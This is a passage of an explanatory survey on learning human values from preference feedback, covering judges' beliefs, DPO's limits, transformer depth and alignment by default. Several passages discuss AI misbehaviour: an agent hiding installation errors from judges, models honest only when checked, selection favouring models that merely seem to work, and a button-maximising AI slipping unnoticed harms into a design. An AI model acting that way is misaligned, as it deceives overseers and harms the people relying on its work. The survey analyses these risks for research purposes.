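Knowing $B$ led to the best policy in three cases out of four. In the first row it made no difference, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. The second row had the same ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. The algorithm also received exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences, so the experiment checks the algebra but not whether anyone could obtain $B$ for a real person.

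A rough estimate of $B$ may be good enough when the ambiguity is zero, because small errors in $B$ then cause only small errors in $G$. Otherwise, modelling the judge can lead to worse behaviour than simply maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues construct a case where this happens with some of the return functions that fit the feedback.

### Beliefs about what the AI will do next

A judge who has seen everything that happened may still have to guess what would happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. A judge who expects flawless driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference will go over the edge if it turns out to be clumsy. If the judge expects clumsy driving, they will prefer the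 inland road, which wastes time if the car drives well.

To test whether such expectations affect people's choices, the researchers showed participants pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and left less room for error, while the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Of 259 people recruited, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

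The groups' preferences differed overall ($p = 0.033$), and the two groups that had watched videos differed from each other ($p = 0.015$). People who had seen the crash leaned towards the cautious clips. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each video group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group.

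The analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Besides changing beliefs about one car, a crash video could also make people value caution more for a while. Still, everyone judged the same kind of clips, and what they had watched earlier changed their answers. A reward model trained on the choices of people who saw the crash would treat their low opinion of the car as a preference for slow driving.

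Dandekar and colleagues also argue that judges should expect the best policy that training on their own answers could produce, which may fall well short of perfect driving. They tested this with simulated judges in a small grid world with cliffs, where the agent took random steps at a fixed rate and the judge assumed some rate. At three of the four rates tested, the agent did best when the judge's assumption was correct. But when the agent took random steps 10% of the time, it did better with a judge who assumed it took none. The gains from a correct assumption were sometimes slight. At a rate of 30%, for example, the average return was −3.70 with a correct assumption and −4.07 with an assumption of perfect control.

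This kind of distortion depends on a forecast, so showing judges more of what happened would not remove it. The researchers recommend telling judges about the agent's known limitations, or collecting preferences in rounds and showing judges the latest version of the agent before each one. Collecting in rounds would also help when judges' beliefs are calibrated at first but go out of date during training.

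### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Judges who know all the facts can still make choices that conflict with their own values. To correct for this, a developer has to separate the judges' values from their reasoning errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone is never enough to do this.

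"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, with whatever skill, bias or confusion the person has, so the person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in every possible situation, still has to work out which pair produced it.

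Let $p$ be a perfectly rational planner, which always picks the actions that do best by the reward function it receives. Define an anti-rational planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so that it always picks the actions that do worst. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

A person who wants $R$ and pursues it perfectly therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants $-R$ and always chooses the worst way to get it. The same ambiguity affects comparisons. If a judge picks A over B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores A one point above B. But a judge who tends to pick the worse answer, with the same amount of noise, would also pick A 73% of the time if A were one point below B.

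There are other alternatives too, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy, and one can always define such a planner.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. The pair $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

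Some absurd pairs are even simpler. One describes a person who wants nothing and has a planner that just lists everything they do. Another describes a person whose only desire is to do exactly what they already do. Any pair that generates the policy must contain at least the information in the policy, and these two contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A believable pair also has to specify the person's mistakes. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and it seems to have more effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and errors would include many such details, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs. The proof shows that the absurd pairs are simple, but only informal arguments support the claim that a believable pair must be more complicated.

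Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a normative assumption is needed, meaning an assumption about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that observing behaviour cannot establish. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and largely agree on them, which is why they don't assume that a chess player who loses wanted to lose. The normative assumption in the Bradley–Terry model is that people pick the answer they value more at least half the time.

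Looking inside the process that produces the behaviour can help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The same call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites here. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but one would still have to be sure that a variable called "cards" really stands for the cards.

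Nobody believes that annotators are anti-rational, so one mild assumption rules out $-R$. The result matters more for less extreme cases. Suppose judges tend to prefer longer answers. They may value thoroughness, or they may be mistaking length for care, and their choices could be identical either way. A developer should reward length only if the judges value thoroughness. Asking them, or giving them time to check the content, may produce good evidence about which explanation is right, but someone still has to decide that their later judgments count for more than their first ones.

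Some recent work assumes only that people get better with practice, which is a weaker assumption than that they act rationally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), an observer watches someone who is still learning which choices suit them, such as a viewer who tries different kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Two versions of the assumption lead to different results.

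- The learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn to make good choices by copying the learner's latest one, but can't always learn how much the learner values each option. Someone who nearly always picks thrillers reveals little about how much worse the comedies are.
- The learner keeps choosing with Bradley–Terry-style noise, and their estimates of each option's value converge to the truth. The observer can then recover the values themselves, once their overall level is fixed.

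Both versions rule out the anti-rational planner, which never improves, by assuming that what people end up doing shows what they wanted all along. That is itself a normative assumption, and it would be a poor one for someone who has developed a bad habit.

### Modelling what judges believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a judge's beliefs with a short list of features, because nobody could write down a probability for every sequence of events that might lie behind a long log, and judges don't think in such terms anyway. Each piece of behaviour has a true amount of each feature and an amount that the judge believes it has. The judge's values are a set of weights on the features. A developer who knew what the judge believed could treat the feedback as a judgment of the behaviour the judge thought had occurred. In an early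 OpenAI experiment, for instance, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

Lang and Forré's example about computer code shows how this can make mistaken feedback usable. The features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A judge rates four pieces of code, believing that none has a vulnerability, although one does. The ratings therefore contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and are compatible with a reward function that favours them.

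The example can be extended with a fifth piece of code, which is also valid but has a vulnerability that the judge notices. The judge might give this code −3 points and give 2 points to the code with the unnoticed vulnerability, whose only other relevant feature is that it is valid. If the developer knows which flaw the judge missed, they can infer from the 2-point rating that validity adds 2 points, and from the −3 rating that a vulnerability subtracts 5. The code with the unnoticed vulnerability should therefore also have received −3. For this to work in general, the combinations of features that judges believe they have seen must be varied enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that can really occur.

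This requires the developer to know which flaw the judge missed. Lang and Forré try to relax the requirement by replacing the true belief model with a substitute, which must be able to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback must leave it no ambiguity. They suggest building the substitute from the internal features of a capable AI model. Interpretability researchers have found that linear maps can turn a language model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, so a capable model's features might include the judge's concepts in some form.

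No experiments have tested this proposal yet, and its two requirements are in tension. A richer set of features is more likely to include the judge's concepts, but a substitute for the true model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model itself, so it may need more feedback. Besides a set of concepts, a belief model also needs to predict what a particular judge would notice in a particular piece of code. An AI model that can find the vulnerability can't necessarily predict whether a tired reviewer would miss it.

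### Teaching judges to match the model

Developers can try to get judges to choose the way the assumed model of choice predicts, instead of changing the model to match the judges. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). They used a simple delivery game in which players lose a point for each move and gain points for coins and for reaching the goal. Participants first learned these rewards, then compared short clips of play.

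The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but it also counts as high regret because buying the ticket was unwise. The preferences of people in the control groups were already closer to the regret model than to the usual one.

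- Showing people each clip's total reward or its regret moved their choices towards the corresponding model ($p < 0.01$ for both, with about 40 people per group). In practice a developer can't do this, because the rewards are what the training is supposed to discover.
- Training people to calculate either quantity also worked ($p < 0.01$ for both, with 10 per group). When they moved on to a different game, training in total reward carried over but training in regret did not, probably because it was tiring.
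- Changing the question had weaker effects, with nine or ten people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards total reward ($p < 0.05$), but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on regret.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people weigh the points in each clip together with the prospects at its end. The question did not significantly shift answers in that direction, but it did significantly shift them towards the regret model. Making people's choices fit a model better also did not always improve learning. People trained in total reward made choices that fitted the model well, but the reward functions learned from them performed worse than those learned from untrained people.

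Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could detect that only because they had set the true rewards themselves. No such check exists for judgements of tact or kindness, and a judge trained to apply a rule may stop consulting the values that the developer hoped to learn. The method makes most sense where annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because their job then includes replacing their own habits with a rule. The choice between these models matters little when judges compare single chat replies, but it will matter more as developers collect comparisons of long conversations and agents' work.

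### Asking the AI what it knows

In the CUDA example, the judge is unsure whether the installation failed. The agent's own records would settle this, so the judge could ask the agent. A truthful answer would restore full observation, with no need to model the judge's beliefs. Getting such answers is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as unsolved. Solving it requires understanding the AI model's beliefs and translating its concepts into human ones.

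The developer also has to train the answers, which is difficult. If judges can't check them, they will give "I stopped after the driver" the same rating whether or not it is true, and they may rate an answer that fits their beliefs above a surprising truth. The training would then reward whatever sounds right to the judges, which is the original problem. Questions that developers can check give better training, but the model also has to answer honestly when they can't check, and a model that is honest only where someone might check would score as well as one that is always honest.

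Lang and colleagues also mention a more modest option: combining cheap ratings based on partial observations with a smaller number of expensive ratings based on full ones. If a developer inspected the machine after a random sample of silent logs and gave the judges the results, some hidden failures would receive their true return of −5. If CUDA installed successfully half the time, and judges without inspection results were evenly split between the two explanations, the agent would lose its incentive to discard errors once inspections covered more than two thirds of silent logs.

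## Whether the trained model can carry out the computation

Suppose the judges have settled values and know all the facts, they choose with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the developer can collect any number of comparisons. Premise 3 could still hold, because the network may be unable to produce the right answers even after training on these data. Perhaps no setting of its parameters produces the right policy, or the right answer takes more steps than the network performs before producing an output.

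### When the best policy is out of reach

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take any form. But a real network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing one changes the responses to many prompts. Each setting of the parameters corresponds to one implicit reward function, so the network can express only some reward functions. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO projects the true reward function onto the set that the network can express. Like any Bradley–Terry fit, it picks the member of that set whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the set contains the true reward function, DPO finds it and produces the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise DPO is misspecified, and the result depends on which pairs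 the developer collected. Pooling judges who disagree can cause the same dependence, but here the network's limits cause it even when the judges are faultless.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The starting model gives each with probability one third. Training can change only one parameter, $\theta$, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely, but C's probability is always between theirs. C has the lowest true reward, so no value of $\theta$ can reproduce the true order.

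Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Judges favour A by one point, and DPO matches this by setting $\beta\theta$ to about 1 (with $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ is about 0.1). The implicit rewards are then about 1, −1 and 0, which puts A above B, although B is the better response.

| Response | True reward | Starting model | DPO | RLHF | Best policy without the restriction |
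|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.2% |
| B | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| C | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 | 2.07 |

Training with DPO has made the model worse. RLHF avoids this because its reward model is separate from the policy and can learn the scores 2, 3 and 1. The second stage then searches for the $\theta$ with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. That $\theta$ is about −0.05. With an accurate reward model, this search can't produce a model worse than the starting one, since it can leave $\theta$ at zero.

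The differences in the table are small only because $\beta = 10$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO trained on the same comparisons gives A more than 99.99% of the time, for an expected reward of 2.00, while RLHF almost always gives B, for an expected reward of 3.00.

DPO's result depends on how often each pair is compared, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't change it. If the A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once the A–C pair makes up more than about 65% of the data. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO arrives at $\theta = -0.05$, just as RLHF does. A developer who doesn't know the true rewards has no obvious way to choose the right proportions.

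### Giving DPO more room

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which attaches an adjustable number to each response in the training data and adds it to that response's implicit reward in the loss. If these numbers were unrestricted, training could fit all the choices by adjusting them alone, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to combinations that, to a first approximation, do not change which policy RLHF would select.

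In the example, this restriction requires A and B to receive the same addition. Adding 1.5 to both and setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ gives total scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the gaps between them match the true gaps exactly. $\theta$ is then −0.05, the RLHF solution, whatever mixture of pairs the developer collected. Enforcing the restriction exactly would take too much computation for large networks, so AuxDPO instead adds a penalty for breaking it within each batch of training data.

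The tests used two benchmarks and three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training data came either from the benchmark itself or from UltraFeedback, a general collection of AI-judged comparisons. AuxDPO beat DPO at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and data source. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering law, chemistry and other subjects. The starting model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, the score was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on the exam's own questions, it was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

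AuxDPO was also clearly ahead when training could change only a small part of the network, which is where the theory predicts the most trouble for DPO. But the extra numbers may also help in other ways, such as compensating for mistakes in the labels, so the size of the gains doesn't measure how badly misspecified DPO was. Exam scores are also weak evidence about tact or fairness.

### When a separate reward model helps

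RLHF uses both a reward model and a policy, and either can be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse each case assuming unlimited data. They measure success by expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both find it | DPO finds it, but RLHF may not |
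| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF does as well as the network allows, but DPO may do worse | Either may do better |

When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express exactly the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. In that case, online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, can outperform both. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO can't always match RLHF.

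Reward models have often been much smaller than the policies they train. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters and its policy 175 billion, which might seem to favour DPO. But the policy also has the harder task. A reward model reads a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. Shi and colleagues write the value of a token that doesn't end the response as

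$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{q^*(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s$ is the next token. At the last token, $q^*$ is simply the true reward. Each value depends on the values of the possible next tokens, which depend on those of the tokens after them.

Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" or "No" and then gives an explanation, and judges care only whether the explanation is sound. A sound explanation gets a reward of 1 and an unsound one gets 0. If the starting model follows "Yes" with a sound explanation 90% of the time and "No" with one 10% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the value of "Yes" is 0.95 and the value of "No" is 0.25. The policy has to learn this gap of 0.7 even though the judges ignore the opening word. This requires predicting what the starting model would write next, which the reward model never has to do.

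The same difference can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't shrink faster than $d/n$, because forecasts of the second token spread the reward over all the features. The advantage may be modest, since an earlier study found that between 4% and 8% of the features mattered in one fine-tuned reward model. If 500 out of 10,000 matter, $k \log d$ is about 4,600, so the improvement is roughly twofold, ignoring constants. Achieving this improvement also requires searching over small sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. The proven bound for a practical method is no better than DPO's in the range where DPO's limit applies.

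Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the table. The researchers treated an existing reward model as the true one. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than DPO. When they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, DPO did better. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments with larger Llama and Tülu 2 models, in which RLHF with a good reward signal beat DPO.

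### Learning the words instead of the meaning

Two reward models can fit the training comparisons equally well but generalise differently because they compute the score differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models, which have a separate output layer for the score, with the implicit rewards that DPO trains.

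In one test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both were 100% accurate on these responses. After the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had led the implicit rewards to rank almost every paraphrased disagreement above the paraphrased agreement.

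An explicit reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Pretrained networks tend to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, so raising the score of one sentence also raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit reward rises only if the response's exact tokens become more probable. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so other possible tokens become less probable. Training on "I agree" can therefore lower the implicit reward of "Yes, that's right".

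The effect was smaller with ordinary training data, and it sometimes reversed. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | General chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
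| Mathematics | Same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. An implicit reward that fails on paraphrases may do little harm to the policy, which mostly uses the wording it learned in training. The failure matters more when a new situation requires different wording, or when a developer uses the implicit reward to rank text that another model wrote.

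### How much carries over to large models

Gopalan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Razin and colleagues trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters in their experiments. Unlike the policy in the three-response example, which can move in only one direction, a network with billions of parameters can move in many, and it can usually fit a given set of comparisons closely.

No network, however large, can express every possible reward function, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. But human values aren't an arbitrary list of scores, and a large network may come close to them. The three-response example proves that perfect, unlimited data can't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show how much a large model loses.

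Other effects depend less on model size. Token probabilities sum to one in a network of any size, and the policy must always generate its first words before the rest of its answer. Large models may compensate with better internal representations, but the experiments are too small to show how much.

Switching from DPO to RLHF also leaves part of the problem unsolved. In the three-response example, RLHF reached an expected reward of 2.02, while an unrestricted policy could reach 2.07. A better training method finds the best policy the network can express, but that policy may still not perform the computation behind the judges' choices.

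### What one pass can compute

A network also has limited running time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works only from the results of the previous one, so a single pass through a 40-layer network allows 40 rounds of computation in sequence. A longer input increases the work done in each round but not the number of rounds.

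According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, under standard assumptions about numerical precision. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs.

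Written reasoning removes the limit because, on each pass, the network reads the tokens it has already written. In one idealised version, a transformer that can write a polynomial number of tokens solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰. Researchers believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved it.

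According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a network that receives a list of links between points probably can't determine in general, in a single pass, whether any route joins two of them. Whether a new rule would eventually harm a particular group, through a chain of consequences, is a similar question. Widening the layers is impractical. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), their width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input, while adding layers in proportion to the logarithm of that length would be enough.

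*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth procedure can reach. It proves that erasing a model's written reasoning, or replacing it with filler, lowers the model's accuracy to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained.

One experiment tested this by asking models which of an object's 60 possible orientations results from a series of rotations. If the usual beliefs about TC⁰ are correct, a transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps can't exceed 1 in 60 on long series, the same as guessing. Small four-layer transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of the written steps, they were right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still depended on their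 written steps, scoring 71% to 80% with them and under 2% without them.

Networks that had learned to answer without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Larger models also depend on written reasoning for less artificial tasks. Replacing Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 82 percentage points.

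These results don't identify any particular value judgement that a model can't make. Current large models have far more than eight layers, and the theory describes what happens as problems grow. Noticing that a reply is rude probably takes few sequential steps, while simulating several rounds of bargaining among five people may take many. He and colleagues know the limit only for artificial tasks such as the rotations, so we can't tell from their work which moral questions need written reasoning.

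### Reward models that reason before scoring

The limit on a single pass matters most for the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a standard reward model scores a prompt and response in a single pass. DPO's implicit reward has the same limit, because a network can compute the probability of every token in an existing response in one pass. The policy is less limited when it is used, because it can write out its reasoning before it answers. RLHF can therefore use scores from a model that doesn't reason at length to train a policy that does.

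This need not be a problem if the reasoning is written out in the response. He et al. point out that a one-pass grader can check an argument when each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps, because it can check all the steps at once. It can't reliably check a step that depends on a long computation that isn't written out. If the response contains only a conclusion, checking it may be as hard as reaching it. A one-pass scorer could thus assess an answer that explains why each neighbour of a noisy party would accept the noise, but if the answer is only "they would all agree", the scorer has to work out each neighbour's reaction itself.

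Some recent reward models write out reasoning. The simplest design prompts a language model to judge whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In tests by Razin and colleagues, models of this type generalised much as other explicit reward models did. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an analysis of the candidate responses. A second network, which starts as a copy of the first but outputs a number, reads the analysis and scores each response. The second network can therefore use evidence in the analysis, and the system isn't limited to verdicts in words.

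A scorer that writes out its reasoning first is not limited to what it can compute in one pass. It still produces the final score in a single pass over the finished analysis, so it has to write out any long computation. Developers can't keep the whole benefit by training a one-pass scorer to imitate a reasoning one, because He and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any model that answers in one pass, including one that learned from written reasoning.

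Reasoning also takes a lot of compute when reinforcement learning has to score very many responses. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reduces the compute by reserving long reasoning for uncertain cases. The model makes five quick attempts in parallel and checks whether they agree, with a threshold of 80%. This would work well for questions where quick judgements vary. But a model that has stored the rule "do not jump the queue" might refuse the customer with the wrong coffee in all five attempts, and then it would never start the reasoning that could have corrected it.

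### Having the capacity and using it

A network may be able to perform a computation and still not learn to do so. He and colleagues found a clear case with a different set of 60 operations. A fixed-depth network could in principle get every answer right with this set, but the four-layer networks they trained without written steps were right only a quarter of the time on long series. Training did not find parameters that would have worked better.

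A trained model can also recognize correct answers that it can't produce. Razin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on a puzzle in which it had to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route itself. DPO training requires only that correct answers become more probable relative to incorrect ones. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the implicit reward is one point higher for correct answers, their probability need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that started out giving a correct answer once in a billion attempts may still give one only once in about 45,000 after training.

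The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from Levine, Franklin and colleagues, whose theory treats rules as stored approximations of bargains. They gave 240 dilemmas about AI agents to four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the easy half, breaking a rule would do serious harm for a small gain, while in the hard half, breaking one would do little harm and benefit everyone involved. Each model answered with four different prompts.

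- The minimal prompt asked only for yes or no. The models were reasonably accurate, but noticeably less so on the hard cases.
- The rule prompt told the model to find the most obvious rule and apply it. This used few tokens, but accuracy on the hard cases was low.
- The bargaining prompt told the model to list the people affected, simulate a negotiation and report what they would agree to. Accuracy was nearly perfect on both halves, at the highest cost in tokens.
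- The last prompt had the model choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. It used fewer tokens than bargaining and was more accurate than rules on the hard cases. It helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

In one hard case, an AI assistant can save a project only by retrieving a work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who can't be reached. The project's success would secure Chloe's job for two years. DeepSeek R1 rejected retrieving the email with the minimal prompt and the rule prompt, and approved it with the other two. Its parameters were the same throughout, so it was able to simulate the bargain even when it answered according to the rule.

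The researchers set the correct answers by asking which outcome would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat that same standard as the moral one. High accuracy therefore shows that the models could carry out the procedure, but not whether people would approve of the results. Chloe, for example, might want her archive to stay private because she doesn't trust an AI agent to guess what she would consent to. The bargaining prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would set no precedent, which excluded the question of what would happen if every AI agent reasoned this way.

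The experiment doesn't measure what the models can do in a single pass either. All four are reasoning models, and the minimal prompt restricted only their visible answers, so they may have reasoned privately before saying yes or no.

Premise 3 is false if it means that language models can't simulate the reasoning behind a moral rule. But it is uncertain whether preference-based fine-tuning leads them to do so without a special prompt. Suppose that 99 of every 100 comparisons in a dataset involve easy cases, where applying the rule gives the same answer as simulating a bargain. Only the remaining 1% then favours a policy that always bargains over one that always applies the rule. If developers also penalise long answers, training may favour the rule overall. For example, if a mistake loses one point, always bargaining scores higher only if the penalty for its extra length averages less than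 a hundredth of a point per case.

Levine and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on examples of such reasoning, or using reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for both accuracy and effort. A model trained this way could save its effort for hard cases, but it would have to recognise them before reasoning about them. Chloe's archive, for example, looks like an ordinary privacy question until someone asks what she stands to lose.

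## Whether pretraining already supplies what the preference data omit

DeepSeek R1 could simulate the bargain with Chloe, though it may never have learned how from preference data. Large language models learn from text full of advice, court judgments, novels and quarrels about who wronged whom, and predicting such text well requires some grasp of what people want and how they justify it. According to premise 4, many models fit the preference data and training does not select the right one. But fine-tuning starts from a network that may already represent the right values, in which case the preference data only have to pick them out.

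Selecting a rule that a network has already learned takes much less information than specifying values from nothing. The earlier table with 20 yes-or-no features left more than a million verdicts open. If a network already held 1,000 candidate rules, ten well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify the right one, since each could halve the number remaining. This best case for preference-based fine-tuning requires pretraining to produce the right representation and fine-tuning to use it.

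### Alignment by default

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, also made this optimistic case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He argues that predictive power alone is not enough, because a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict their behavior and contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to look.

Neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees in a simple way, for example as the activity of one neuron or as one direction in the activity of several. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. A system with limited memory needs summaries like this. Trees are a messy product of evolution, as human values are, so that messiness does not rule out a simple representation. Wentworth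 puts the chance that prediction-trained systems end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

The next step is less likely to succeed. Any data about what people want are a proxy for their values, and a learner can fit the data by modelling either those values or the process that produced the data. Wentworth hopes that the learner will use the values because it already represents them and they fit well enough. He gives this a 10–20% chance if the representation exists. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%. His overall figure is about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run, when the first aligned AI would have to align its successors. These are one person's guesses, made two years before InstructGPT.

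The hope that pretraining supplies what the preference data omit depends on those data being good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal how the judges depart from them. Suppose a habit, such as favouring long answers, affects one comparison in a hundred. In those cases the better answer deserves a one-point lead, but the judges choose as if the worse one had it. Each such case favours an exact model of the judges over a model of their values by an average of 0.46 in log-probability. The evidence therefore favours the model of the judges by about 100 to 1 after 1,000 comparisons, and by about $10^{20}$ to 1 after 10,000. If the model of their values started out a million times more probable because the network already represented those values, it would still be more probable after 1,000 comparisons but not after 10,000. Neural networks are not ideal statisticians, so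 the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, which is that more feedback of the same kind can favour learning the judges' habits over their values.

Developers also try many training methods and keep the models that seem to work. Wentworth expects this to fail mainly through deception, which need not be intentional, because the selection favours models that are good at seeming to work.

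### Knowing and caring

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the pointers problem would persist for a very capable AI. He argued that such an AI would probably understand what people mean by their words, and even what they would mean if they were more intelligent and had more coherent concepts.

Wentworth replied that the AI also has to act on that understanding. He imagined an AI trained to maximise how often a person pushes a button. The person offers to push it in exchange for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what the person intends and still supply a design with side effects that the person is unlikely to notice before pushing the button.

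Ngo accepted this but considered it a separate problem of motivation. Someone could talk to an alien until they shared a concept of human happiness, and the alien might still not care about it. For Wentworth, a pointer has to specify the concept well enough for someone to build an instruction or training signal from it, which a matching concept inside the AI does not do by itself. Ngo objected that what counts as a pointer then depends on the learner. One alien might obey any command it understood, another might need a few labelled examples, and a third might acquire human values only through neurosurgery.

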